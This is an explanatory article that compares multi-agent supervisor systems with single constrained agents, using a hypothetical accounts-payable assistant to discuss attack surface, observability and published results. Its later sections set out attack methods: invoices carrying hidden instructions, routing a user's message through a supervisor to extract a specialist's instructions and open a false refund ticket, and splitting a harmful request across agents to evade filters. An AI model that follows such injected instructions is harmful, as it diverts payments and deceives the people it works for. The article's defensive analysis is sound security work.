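# Supervisor-and-specialist AI agent systems compared with single constrained agents: attack surface, observability and risk

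## The two designs and a running example

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a request, picks an action from a set of software tools, reads the result, and picks again until the task looks finished or the run reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of steps. In Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents*, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang use "agent" only for systems in which the model directs its own process in this way. They call a system a workflow if a programmer has fixed the order of the steps in code.

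There are two main ways to build an agent for a job. The first is a single constrained agent, in which one model has all the tools the job needs and ordinary software limits its tools, permissions and steps. The second is a team, in which a supervisor agent divides the request among specialist agents, each with its own tools and instructions, and combines their results. Teams are now common. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found support for multiple agents in nine. Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) announced stable versions of several ready-made team patterns, including one in which a manager agent decides how the specialists should work.

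A team of agents may do some jobs better or faster than a single agent. But the agents have to exchange messages, which gives an attacker more to interfere with and an investigator more to reconstruct afterwards.

### One invoice through each design

The running example is an imaginary assistant for accounts payable, the office that pays a firm's suppliers. The assistant reads supplier emails, looks up vendor records and schedules payments. On Monday a clerk asks it to pay the invoices due that week. The mailbox holds one invoice, from a paper supplier, for $3,200.

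Design A is one agent with tools for mail, records and payments. Ordinary code around the payments tool enforces two rules that the model cannot change. The payee must be on a fixed list, and a person must approve any payment above $5,000.

The program starts the run by sending the model its standing instructions, a description of each tool and the clerk's request. The model calls the mail tool, and the program runs the call and adds the text of the email to the conversation. Next the model calls the records tool and reads the supplier's bank details, then calls the payments tool with a payee, a sum and a date. The payee is on the list and the sum is under the threshold, so the code allows the payment. The model then writes the clerk a short report.

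*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) writes this loop as three equations. Let hₜ be the history of the run up to step t. The agent picks an action aₜ = π(hₜ), where π is how the model chooses. The environment returns an observation oₜ = E(aₜ). Adding the pair (aₜ, oₜ) to the end of hₜ gives the next history, hₜ₊₁. Design A has only one such history, so the supplier's email, including anything that should not be in it, is still there when the model chooses the payment. On Kim and colleagues' definition, an agent that reviews its own work still counts as one agent, because one loop makes all the decisions.

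Design B replaces the one agent with a supervisor and three specialists, for mail, records and payments. A builder can add the payee list and the approval rule to this design or leave them out. The same request now takes a longer route:

1. The supervisor reads the clerk's request. Its tools are the three specialists, which it knows by name and a short description.
2. It calls the mail specialist with a written task: find the invoices due this week and report the supplier and the sum. The mail specialist starts with an empty history, and the task reaches it in the form of a user's message.
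3. The mail specialist runs its own loop, reads the email and writes a final message. Only that message goes back to the supervisor.
4. The supervisor asks the records specialist for the supplier's bank details and gets a final message in the same way.
5. The supervisor writes an order to the payments specialist with the payee, account, sum and date. The payments specialist calls the payments tool and reports back, and the supervisor answers the clerk.

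These are the default mechanics in LangChain's *Subagents*, part of the documentation for a software library for building agents. LangChain warns of a common failure in which a specialist does the work but omits the result from its final message, so the supervisor never gets it.

Both designs make the same three calls to mail, records and payments. Design B adds three delegations, which means six messages between agents, each written by one model and interpreted by another. It also has four histories where Design A has one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting chain of authority, in which the user deals only with the top agent and every agent below treats its caller as its user. The payments specialist therefore takes the supervisor's order much as Design A's agent takes the clerk's. It has not seen the email or the vendor record, so it cannot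 tell which of them the account number came from unless the supervisor tells it.

*OMNI-LEAK* (2026), a study of data leaks in such systems, describes the supervisor as the only agent with a complete view of the system. That view covers which agents exist and what they are for but, with LangChain's defaults, not what the specialists read or did along the way.

### Supervisor, chain and mesh

A system's topology is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. Design B is a star because every message passes through the supervisor. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compares stars with chains and meshes. The accounts-payable assistant could also be built as a chain or a mesh.

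In a chain, the mail agent would pass its output to the records agent, which would pass its own to the payments agent, always in that order. A supervisor instead chooses each step during the run. If the records specialist finds no matching purchase order, the supervisor can send the mail specialist back to look for one, or end the run. In a mesh, the payments agent could write directly to the mail agent to check an account number, and no agent would be in charge of the run.

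The terms vary between sources. Many papers call the supervisor an "orchestrator" or a "hub", and OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs* calls it a "manager". Kim and colleagues call the star "centralized" and the mesh "decentralized". LangChain calls the mesh a "network".

In Design B, the supervisor always calls specialists as tools, so each specialist returns a result and the supervisor keeps control. A handoff looks similar, but the specialist takes over the conversation and replies to the user itself. UK AISI's *Multi Agent*, the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, specifies that an agent that receives a handoff can also see the conversation so far. If the mail agent handed off to the payments agent, the payments agent could end up reading the supplier's email after all.

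### Three sources of trouble

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report for an agent that used a web browser on a person's behalf, groups the agent's risks by source: harmful user requests, hostile websites, and model mistakes. All three can affect the accounts-payable assistant.

- **A malicious user.** A dishonest clerk asks the assistant to pay a shell company that the clerk owns.
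- **Malicious content.** The clerk is honest, but an outsider sends an invoice with hidden instructions to pay a different account.
- **An honest mistake.** Nobody attacks anything. The assistant reads $3,200 as $32,000, or pays the same invoice twice.

Agents also make mistakes when no one is attacking them. OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe, and included an email to the wrong recipient. The model dates from January 2025, so the error rate is weak evidence about current models, but separating reversible from irreversible errors is still useful when assessing a payments system.

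The three are worth keeping apart because a safeguard against one may do nothing about another. A model that refuses to help a fraudster may still follow instructions in hidden text, because the clerk's request was legitimate. A check for duplicate invoices that catches an honest double payment misses a forged invoice with a new number. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, a framework for testing the security of agent teams, tried four defences against a malicious user, a compromised agent and colluding agents, and found that none worked against all the attacks.

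The same caution applies to interpreting experiments. In Hagag and colleagues' comparison of stars, chains and meshes, the attacker is a malicious user, while Peters-Gill and colleagues study malicious content. A high failure rate in one of these studies is weak evidence about the danger from the other kind of attack.

### The terms, with the invoice as the example

The *attack surface* of a system is all the points where an attacker can put in content or take control. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also counts points where an attacker can extract data, and places all these points on the boundary of a system or of an element within it. The supplier mailbox is part of the attack surface in both designs. In Design B, each specialist is an element with its own boundary, so the attack surface also includes the supervisor's order to the payments specialist,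 although no outsider can write to it directly.

In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads while working, such as the doctored invoice above. NIST (2025) notes in a taxonomy of attacks on AI that the attacker is a third party and the victim is often the system's own user. David C explains why the attack works in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far and enforces no boundary between instructions and data. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this, and advises builders to focus on limiting what a misled system can do.

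*Attack success rate* is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal in a test. If testers send 200 doctored invoices and 10 lead to a payment to the wrong account, the rate is 5%. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured 12.9% for teams of agents without their defence. Such figures depend on what the testers count as success. In ORBIT, Hagag and colleagues give run j a score ASⱼ of 1 if at least one agent in it carried out a harmful action and 0 otherwise, and average over the N runs:

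ASR = (AS₁ + AS₂ + … + ASₙ) / N, with n = N

In their study of topologies, Hagag and colleagues distinguish runs with some harmful action from runs in which the attacker achieved the full objective. Suppose an attacker wants to divert three payments and diverts only one. That run is a success under the ORBIT rule but not under the stricter measure, which requires all three.

*Observability* is how fully one can reconstruct, from recorded data, what each agent saw, decided and did. A *trace* is the linked record of one run, with a timed entry, called a span, for each model call, tool call and message. If the $3,200 went to the wrong account, an auditor would want to know where the account number came from. In Design A, the answer is in a single history, if someone saved it. In Design B, the auditor needs four histories and the links between them, which a builder can easily fail to keep. LangChain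 notes that when specialists run inside tool functions, its standard command for reading the system's state does not return the specialists' state. An auditor with only the supervisor's records would see the order to pay and the messages before it, but not the email.

A *risk tier* groups uses by how bad, likely and reversible a failure would be. OpenAI sorted Operator's tasks by severity and ease of reversal. It wanted the agent to ask for confirmation before a purchase and to refuse banking transactions, so at launch Operator should have declined the last step of the running example. In the accounts-payable office, looking up a vendor record is low-tier, while a large transfer to a new payee is high-tier because the money may never be recovered. The $5,000 threshold in Design A is a rough line between tiers.

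### What a fair comparison holds constant

Suppose an engineer tests Design A with its payee list and approval rule, then tests Design B without them, and finds that attackers succeed far more often against Design B. It would be tempting to blame the team. But the engineer has changed two things at once, and needs two more tests to tell them apart. The attack success rates below are invented for illustration:

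| | One agent | Supervisor and specialists |
|---|---|---|
| With payee list and approval rule | 1% | 3% |
| Without them | 8% | 12% |

The engineer compared 1% with 12%, a gap of 11 percentage points. Moving from one agent to a team accounts for two of those points if both designs have the safeguards, and four if neither does. Most of the gap comes from the team's missing payee list and approval rule. Any comparison between a constrained single agent and an unconstrained team mixes the effect of adding agents with the effect of removing safeguards.

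A fair comparison therefore holds the model, tools, task and safeguards constant. Kim and colleagues criticize earlier evaluations for giving the competing designs different prompts, tools or computing budgets, which made it impossible to tell what caused the difference in results. They kept all three equal in their own experiment, giving the single agent more rounds because several agents working in parallel complete more steps than one. In their study of topologies, Hagag and colleagues also kept the task prompts and scoring fixed, and gave the single agent every tool available to any member of the team.

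Both designs can usually have the same safeguards. The system can check each payment against the payee list before the payments tool runs, whichever agent calls it, and Microsoft offers tools that pause a team of agents until a person has reviewed the action.

Permissions are harder to equalise. *WeaveMX* (2026), arguing for teams, points out that a single looping agent needs every permission that any step of the work requires. Design A's agent must therefore be able to read mail from strangers and schedule payments, while Design B's mail specialist can do without the payments tool. Removing this separation to make the test even would eliminate one of the main reasons to build a team, so it is better to count it as part of Design B.

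## Deciding whether the task needs several agents

A team of agents is worth its extra messages and records only if it does the job better than one agent would. The broadest controlled evidence on this comes from *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the final version of a December 2025 preprint, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

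### One agent against a team

Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Each model worked in five arrangements. One was a single agent and another was a centralized team of a supervisor and three specialists, much like Design B. In the decentralized team, three agents debated the answer. In the independent team, three agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. The hybrid team was a centralized team whose specialists could also message each other. Anthropic retired one model before it could be tested on the last two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark.

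The results for one agent and for the centralized team, as the share of tasks solved, were:

| Benchmark | One agent | Centralized team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | 0.631 | +80.8% |
| Web research | 0.318 | 0.319 | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 0.629 | 0.621 | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 0.522 | 0.506 | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 0.344 | 0.278 | −19.2% |
| Sequential planning | 0.568 | 0.282 | −50.3% |

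Records of individual runs suggest why the top and bottom rows differ so much. A financial question about a merger splits into news and regulation, company filings, and effects on operations. Three specialists can research these at the same time, whereas the single agent ran a few searches in sequence and covered too little. On the planning benchmark, which uses crafting problems from the game Minecraft, all four kinds of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall in three turns. The centralized team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different specialists, and only the crafting specialist did anything necessary.

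The office benchmark is the closest of the six to accounts payable. It has 16 tools and covers email, calendars and customer records. A supervisor made almost no difference there.

Kim and colleagues give average success rates of 0.466 for one agent and 0.463 for the centralized team. The single agent took 7.2 turns on average and the team took 27.7. The preprint's measure of overhead is the relative increase in turns:

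O = (27.7 − 7.2) / 7.2 × 100% ≈ 285%

Kim and colleagues label the two success rates as covering six benchmarks, but the rates equal the means of only four, excluding the software and command-line tasks. Across all six rows of the table, the means are 0.455 for one agent and 0.439 for the team.

The 285% also does not measure cost directly, because it counts turns, while developers usually pay for models by the token (a word or part of a word). Kim and colleagues separately report 67.7 successes per thousand tokens for one agent and 21.5 for the centralized team, which implies that the team used about three times as many tokens for each success. This seems inconsistent with their statement that every arrangement had the same total of reasoning tokens, unless that total excludes messages between agents. The listed settings also allow a single agent at most 10 steps and three specialists up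 to 45 between them. If the budgets did differ, the team had the larger one and still did not perform better on average.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also looked for a way to predict when a team would help. They fitted a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each factor contributes, to the 260 results. It suggests that the benefit of more agents depends on how well one agent does alone. Leaving out a smaller term for duplicated work, the estimated benefit is proportional to

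0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's success rate, in standard deviations above or below the average. The benefit falls to zero at P = 0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. The explanation is fairly intuitive. An agent that already solves most of the tasks leaves little for others to add, while a team still has to pay for coordination.

Kim and colleagues report that the 45% threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of cases on the software and command-line benchmarks. That figure covers every kind of team. The centralized team, which has a supervisor, did worse than the single agent in all nine cases where the single agent solved at least 45% of the tasks. In the nine cases below 45%, the centralized team did better in five, tied in two and did worse in two.

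So a score above the threshold is a decent reason to stay with one agent, but scoring below it only weakly supports adding a supervisor. In the first table, a single agent scored between 31% and 35% on financial analysis, web research and command-line tasks. Adding a supervisor greatly improved results on financial analysis, did not improve them on web research and made them worse on command-line tasks. Whether the work splits into independent parts seems to matter at least as much as how hard it is.

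The figure of 45% is also much less certain than it looks:

- Each of those 18 cases rests on only 20 tasks, so a single task moves a score by five points. The margins of error are typically about 20 points either way.
- The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 in the formula runs from −0.074 to 0.155. That uncertainty alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.
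- Results from the same benchmark tend to resemble each other, and there were only six benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the p-value of the interaction behind the threshold rose from 0.004 to 0.105, which is above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The plain effect of single-agent success did survive, but that may mostly reflect how easy the tasks are.

In the journal version, Kim and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", which seems right.

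The nine models date from 2025 or earlier, but Kim and colleagues also tested three newer ones on web research. GPT-5.2 went from 45% alone to 48% with a supervisor, Gemini 3.0 Pro from 36% to 44%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. The model that did best alone gained least, as the 45% threshold would suggest. However, the regression wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would be best for all three, though it had picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out combinations of the original models. Models have improved a great deal since, so one agent probably clears 45% on many more of these tasks now. But people also give agents harder tasks, so the threshold does not imply that teams are becoming obsolete.

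### What the error amplification figures measure

The study's most widely quoted finding is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. In a January 2026 blog post for Google, Kim and colleagues described amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. Someone choosing a design could easily conclude that Design B is 4.4 times as likely as Design A to get a payment wrong.

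The preprint defines the 17.2 and 4.4 as a measure of the extra computational work caused by coordination failures, which Kim and colleagues estimated by analysing the tokens in traces. A team can do a lot of this extra work and still get the right answer. The figures cannot show how many times more often teams fail than a single agent, because one agent failed 53.4% of the tasks and twice that rate would exceed 100%.

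The preprint also defines a task-level measure, which is closer to what most readers have in mind. It divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's. For the centralized team, the published success rates give

(1 − 0.463) / (1 − 0.466) = 0.537 / 0.534 ≈ 1.01

Doing the same for the other teams gives:

| Team | Amplification from traces | Task-level ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17.2 | 1.18 |
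| Decentralized | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 1.03 |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 1.01 |

Kim and colleagues put the task-level ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3, but only the independent team falls in that range. They also report that the three kinds of team whose agents check each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, a ratio of about 0.77. These results may not strictly contradict each other, because the measures differ. Together, they show a centralized team wasting more work than a single agent, failing about as many tasks and making fewer factual errors, which is very different from making "4.4 times the errors".

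Amplification did not predict success by itself either. Its main effect in the regression was close to zero (0.014, p = 0.658). Its interaction with the single-agent baseline was significant (−0.080, p = 0.022), meaning that arrangements with high amplification did worse on tasks that one agent handled well. The interaction remained significant after the correction for similar results within a benchmark, but not after a correction for testing 19 effects at once, so I would not give it much weight either. Kim and colleagues also applied a single amplification value per arrangement to every model and benchmark, so the regression cannot easily separate amplification from other differences between the five arrangements. Experiments that plant a known error and follow it are better evidence about how mistakes spread.

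### The developers' case for teams

Companies that build multi-agent systems make the strongest case for them, starting with parallel search. Anthropic's 2025 engineering article *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that a team with a Claude Opus 4 supervisor and Claude Sonnet 4 specialists beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The supervisor divided the companies among specialists and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly in sequence and failed.

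The team also used far more tokens. Anthropic found that a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. On a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Some of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from higher token use, which Kim and colleagues tried to hold constant. This may not matter to a buyer if a team is the only practical way to use more tokens on the problem, but it would be worth trying a single agent with the larger token budget first.

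A single agent cannot always use a larger budget, because its history fills its context. Models can also perform worse as irrelevant text accumulates. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) describes a customer support agent that looks up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. The order history adds more than 2,000 tokens to the agent's context, but the agent needs perhaps 50 to 100 of them. A specialist can read the whole order history and return only the useful part. Anthropic recommends using a specialist when a subtask produces more than about 1,000 tokens and most of them are irrelevant to the main job.

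Anthropic's third case for a team is specialization. An agent with 15 to 20 tools or more may struggle to choose between them, and one set of instructions may conflict with another. There are simpler remedies to try before building a team. A search function that loads tool descriptions only when the agent needs them can cut token use by up to 85%, and software can compress a long history. Anthropic reports that some developers spent months on elaborate teams and then matched their results by improving a single agent's prompt. It also reports that a team usually uses three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent for an equivalent task. Teams often take longer overall too, so their main benefit is thoroughness.

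When builders divide a task among agents, Anthropic advises grouping work that needs the same information, and warns against dividing it by type. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work. LangChain's *How and when to build multi agent systems* summarises a similar argument from the AI company Cognition that using several agents makes it harder to give each one the context it needs. Design B divides its work by type, into mail, records and payments, although all three concern the same invoice. An agent that only checks finished work can still be separate, because it can test a result without knowing how the others produced it.

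Large companies also have an organizational reason to build teams of agents. One department can build an agent for invoices, another for shipping and a third for returns, and each can change its own agent without waiting for the others. But in October 2026, Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advised developers to consider merging such agents into one. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German trade report on the article, notes that under this separate ownership, handoffs lose details, departments build overlapping agents, and each department tests its own part while nobody measures the overall result. In Anthropic's customer projects, a single agent that loaded instructions and tools on demand was often better, and usually cheaper and faster. One customer found it about twice as fast as its team of agents. These are a vendor's anecdotes about unnamed customers,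 but Anthropic sells tokens, so its advice to use fewer of them is somewhat more credible.

### Recent results with newer models

Teams of agents can still outperform a single agent when both use newer models. According to Le Fil IA's *Claude d'Anthropic peut désormais orchestrer jusqu'à 1 000 agents IA en parallèle* (2026), Anthropic hid 70 bugs in a codebase and found that a single agent caught at most 27, while a team consistently caught 66. The feature under test can run up to 1,000 specialists at once, so a larger budget may again explain part of the gap.

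*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how one lead agent and 999 helpers wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. They started from a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from an earlier proof. That proof took dozens of agents and a researcher 11 days and used roughly six billion output tokens, three times as many as the new one.

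This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues, who concluded that a fixed budget is spread too thin beyond three or four agents. But the mathematical team had a much larger budget, and its agents used a shared database to claim tasks and record finished work. The task also suited a team unusually well because it split into many separate statements and software could check each proof. In the earlier project, the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state.

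Teams without a supervisor have done worse. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes a test with more than 650 programming tasks, chosen because their two halves were likely to conflict. The best coding agents lost nearly half their capability when they worked in pairs, and letting them message each other made almost no difference. In Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues' *Worse Together* (2026), simulated users shared a resource such as a budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the group got worse results when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone.

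Greater capability does not reliably solve this. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, a study of eight models, OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. These are older models, but Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a similar problem in more recent ones. Agents can work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but they struggle when they have to deal with each other as peers. Design B uses its specialists as tools, so this evidence is mainly a reason not to turn it into a mesh.

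### Does the accounts-payable assistant need Design B?

The office can settle most of this by answering six questions about its own work.

1. **How often does Design A already succeed?** The office could run it on 100 past invoices for which it knows the correct payment. If the agent gets well over half of them right, a supervisor is more likely to hurt than help. An office would want far better than that before trusting it with money, but clearer instructions and better tools are the first things to try.
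2. **Can the parts run at the same time?** For one invoice they cannot. The payment depends on the bank details, and finding those depends on knowing the supplier. With 300 invoices, the natural division is by invoice, and ordinary code can start a separate copy of Design A for each. The check for duplicate payments would then have to sit in the payments software, since no copy sees the other invoices.
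3. **Does the agent have to read a lot of irrelevant text?** An invoice email is usually short. A dispute over two years of contracts and correspondence would be different, and a specialist that searched them and returned the relevant clauses might help.
4. **Are there too many tools?** Design A has three, well below the 15 to 20 at which Anthropic suggests looking for a remedy.
5. **Do different departments need to own different parts?** The purchasing department could maintain the vendor-records tool and its instructions without having an agent of its own.
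6. **Would a separate checker catch more mistakes?** It might, for example by comparing the invoice with the proposed payment. But code can compare account numbers and sums more cheaply and reliably, provided it has both in a structured form.

None of these answers suggests that the weekly payment run needs a supervisor. If the office later takes on contract disputes, it could add a single search specialist for them. This would follow the advice in Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) to start with the simplest pattern that could work. The main remaining argument for Design B is the security benefit of separating mail from payments.

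## Listing what an attacker can reach in each design

Whether separating mail from payments is safer depends on what an attacker can reach in each design and what they can do from there. An inventory helps answer both questions, and it is best to write one before building anything. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a non-profit known for its lists of security risks, starts threat modeling in much the same way.

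### The inventory

1. List every text source that an agent reads, every model context (all the text a model has in front of it when it chooses an action), every message channel between agents, every shared memory, every credential, and every component that another company supplies.
2. For each item, write down who can change it. Include people who can only do so indirectly, such as a supplier who updates its own bank details through a web form.
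3. For each item, write down who reads it and what that reader can do next, meaning which tools it can use and which agents it can give orders to.

These are the main entries for the accounts-payable assistant:

| Item | Who can write to it | What its reader can do in Design A | What its reader can do in Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier emails | Anyone with the address | Use all three tools | Use the mail tool, report to the supervisor |
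| Vendor records | Purchasing staff | Use all three tools | Use the records tool, report to the supervisor |
| The clerk's request | The clerk | Use all three tools | Give orders to all three specialists |
| Tool descriptions | The developer or an outside vendor | Use all three tools | Use one tool, report to the supervisor |
| The supervisor's orders | The supervisor | No such item | Use one tool, which may be payments |
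| Specialists' results | The specialists | No such item | Give orders to all three specialists |
| Requests for approval | The agent proposing the payment | Approve a large payment | The same, if the builder adds the rule |

Design A has one model context and no channels between agents. Design B has four contexts and six one-way channels, because each of the three specialists receives orders from the supervisor and returns results. Neither design has shared memory. Design A's agent can use the credentials for all three tools. In Design B, each specialist has one credential and the supervisor has none, but the supervisor can order any specialist to use its credential.

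The supplier's email is the most worrying entry. Anyone can send one, and in Design A the agent that reads it can also schedule a payment. In Design B the attacker would have to influence the mail specialist's result, then the supervisor's instruction, and then the payments specialist. Outsiders can't write directly to the channels between agents, so those channels are easy to leave out of an inventory.

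The list should also include the person who approves large payments. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that calls a supplier payment safe because it has checked the policy requirements. False information in the assistant's memory has corrupted the check, and a finance employee approves the fraudulent payment. This could happen with one agent or several. With several, the approval screen may show what one agent intends while hiding the tools that other agents will use to do it (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*).

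### How the number of channels grows

In a star with one supervisor and n specialists, each specialist has one channel for orders and one for results, making 2n one-way channels. In a full mesh of the same n + 1 agents, each agent can write to the n others, making n(n + 1) one-way channels.

| Specialists (n) | Model contexts | Channels in a star | Channels in a mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
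| 10 | 11 | 20 | 110 |
| 300 | 301 | 600 | 90,300 |

In a mesh, a team's attack surface grows with the square of the number of agents. This is often claimed of agent teams in general, but in a plain star, doubling the specialists only doubles the channels.

Shared memory can remove this advantage. If the supervisor and all n specialists can read and write the same notes, each agent can leave text for the n others. That creates n(n + 1) indirect paths, as many as in a mesh. Adding a shared notepad to Design B would create 12 such paths without changing the diagram of who messages whom.

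A count of channels is still a poor measure of risk. Ten more specialists that only did arithmetic would add 20 channels to Design B but very little risk. Giving the mail specialist the payments tool would add no channels, but an agent that reads strangers' emails could then schedule payments.

Counting threats has a similar problem, because the total depends on how finely someone divides them. OWASP lists 17 threats to agents, while Nguyen and colleagues list 193 for teams of agents, after using generative AI to draft about 1,700 candidates. Rating the severity of each threat is more useful, and OWASP has a scoring system for this.

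### Fourteen attacks on a six-agent system

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) measured how often 14 kinds of attack succeeded against a supervisor and five specialists that analyzed financial documents. The attacker could control text that some agent read, but not the agents themselves. Paul and Nandy tried each attack 50 times on each of three models, and counted a success when the targeted agent did something outside its permitted scope. Each rate below is the highest among the three models.

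| Attack | Success rate | Possible against one agent? |
|---|---|---|
| A user's request overrides the standing instructions | 22% | Yes |
| A user's request imitates a system message | 18% | Yes |
| A user's request changes the task partway through | 16% | Yes |
| A document contains instructions | 48% | Yes |
| A reply from outside software contains instructions | 44% | Yes |
| A tool's output format changes to include instructions | 38% | Yes |
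| A tool's description contains instructions | 42% | Yes |
| An agent's result contains instructions for its reader | 36% | No |
| An agent's long reply crowds out the reader's own instructions | 28% | No |
| An agent's result imitates a system message | 34% | No |
| An agent requests work from agents outside the planned path | 26% | No |
| The supervisor sends work to an unsuitable agent | 32% | No |
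| A bad result corrupts the supervisor's combined answer | 28% | No |
| The supervisor fails to end a compromised run | 24% | No |

Seven of these attacks are possible only against a team of agents. They succeeded 29.7% of the time on average, compared with 32.6% for the seven that are also possible against a single agent. A team therefore gives an attacker more options, but in this test the extra options were no more effective than the attacks Design A already faces. The most successful attack was a document with hidden instructions, like the doctored invoice in the running example.

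Paul and Nandy did not run the attacks on a single agent, so their rates cannot show whether a team is more vulnerable overall. The models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) are also old, and reporting the worst result of the three overstates the risk for at least some of them. The supervisor was the most frequent target, with eight of the 14 attacks by Paul and Nandy's count but nine in their table.

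They also tested four defenses, which together reduced the average success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. (The rates they give for each category of attack imply an average of 3.2%.) One defense made each agent sign its messages cryptographically and attach a record of where the content came from. It reduced attacks through messages from 31% to 2.8%, which is surprisingly good because a signature proves which agent sent a message, but not that the content is sound. If a doctored invoice misled Design B's mail specialist, the specialist would still sign its misleading result. The record of where the content came from may have contributed more to the reduction than the signature.

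### Reaching a specialist through the supervisor

Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* describes how a malicious user can reach the specialists through the supervisor. Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested a sample application on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents. The application had a supervisor and three specialists that dealt with energy use.

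The attack had four stages. Unit 42 first worked out whether requests went to a supervisor or a router. It then got the supervisor to describe what each specialist did, although the supervisor's instructions prohibited disclosing its agents or tools. Next, it got the supervisor to pass a message unaltered to a chosen specialist. Finally, the specialist acted on the message. The solar panel specialist revealed the gist of its instructions and, in a separate attack, opened a false support ticket for a refund and free credits. A second specialist, which Unit 42 reached through a router, revealed what its tools did and what inputs they accepted.

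The conditions favored the attacker, who was a legitimate user of the application's chat window. The agents had the default prompts, and Unit 42 had not turned on Bedrock's optional protections, which check and filter requests. Turning on Bedrock's built-in filter for prompt attacks stopped all the attacks, and Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself.

Unit 42 gives no success rates and did not try the same attacks on a single agent. A dishonest customer could also ask a single agent for a false refund ticket. The supervisor-and-specialist system mainly adds a more trusted route for the attacker's words, because the specialist receives them from the supervisor, which it treats as its user.

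Bedrock also has a mode in which a router sends simple requests straight to a specialist, so any checks in the supervisor's instructions do not apply to those requests. The router is another model context, and with n specialists it adds at least n + 1 channels, one to the supervisor and one to each specialist. Design B with such a router would have at least ten channels instead of six.

### Attacks split across agents

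Some attacks are hard to spot in any single message. In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) put a harmless-looking phrase in a user's request and hidden text in the instructions of a specialist that an outside company might have supplied. The attack should work only if the supervisor sends the phrase to that specialist.

Arif and colleagues tested this on three small open models in a star, a chain and a branching network. The attack's average success rate was 23% to 33% before tuning and 60% to 65% after. Safety filters detected the tuned version much less often. A filter that checks one message at a time has little to find, which is one reason protecting each agent separately may not protect the team. Splitting a task can also get a harmful request past agents that would refuse the full request. In Design A, both halves of the attack would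 be in the same context, where a filter could at least check them together.

However, 60% to 65% may be too high for a real system. In the simulation, a part of the request that concerns an account goes to the compromised specialist with probability α. If that part contains the phrase, the probability rises to α + ρ, capped at 1. Arif and colleagues say that the attacker cannot change the routing, but their tuning also sets ρ, which a real attacker might not control. The hidden text also worked without the phrase in up to half of the runs in one setting, so it was not always harmless on its own.

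### How a specialist's label sways the supervisor

A supervisor chooses between specialists partly by their names and descriptions, so an inventory should record who writes them. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when specialists' labels are wrong. A label could give the specialist's model, its tier (frontier or cheaper), or whether it belonged to the supervisor's model family. In each of the 1,890 tasks, a supervisor had four specialists, one of which had a risky goal, such as using a disk-cleaning tool that deletes far too much. The experiment produced 27,826 valid runs across 16 combinations of supervisor model and agent software.

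The supervisor obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks with true family labels and 74.6% with reversed labels. The effect on the team's final action was much smaller. The risky response determined that action in 18.1% of tasks with true labels and 25.3% with reversed ones.

The labels may not explain all of that difference. Each task also came with one of four sets of specialists, and in the example runs that Mao and colleagues describe, the set of models changes with the label.

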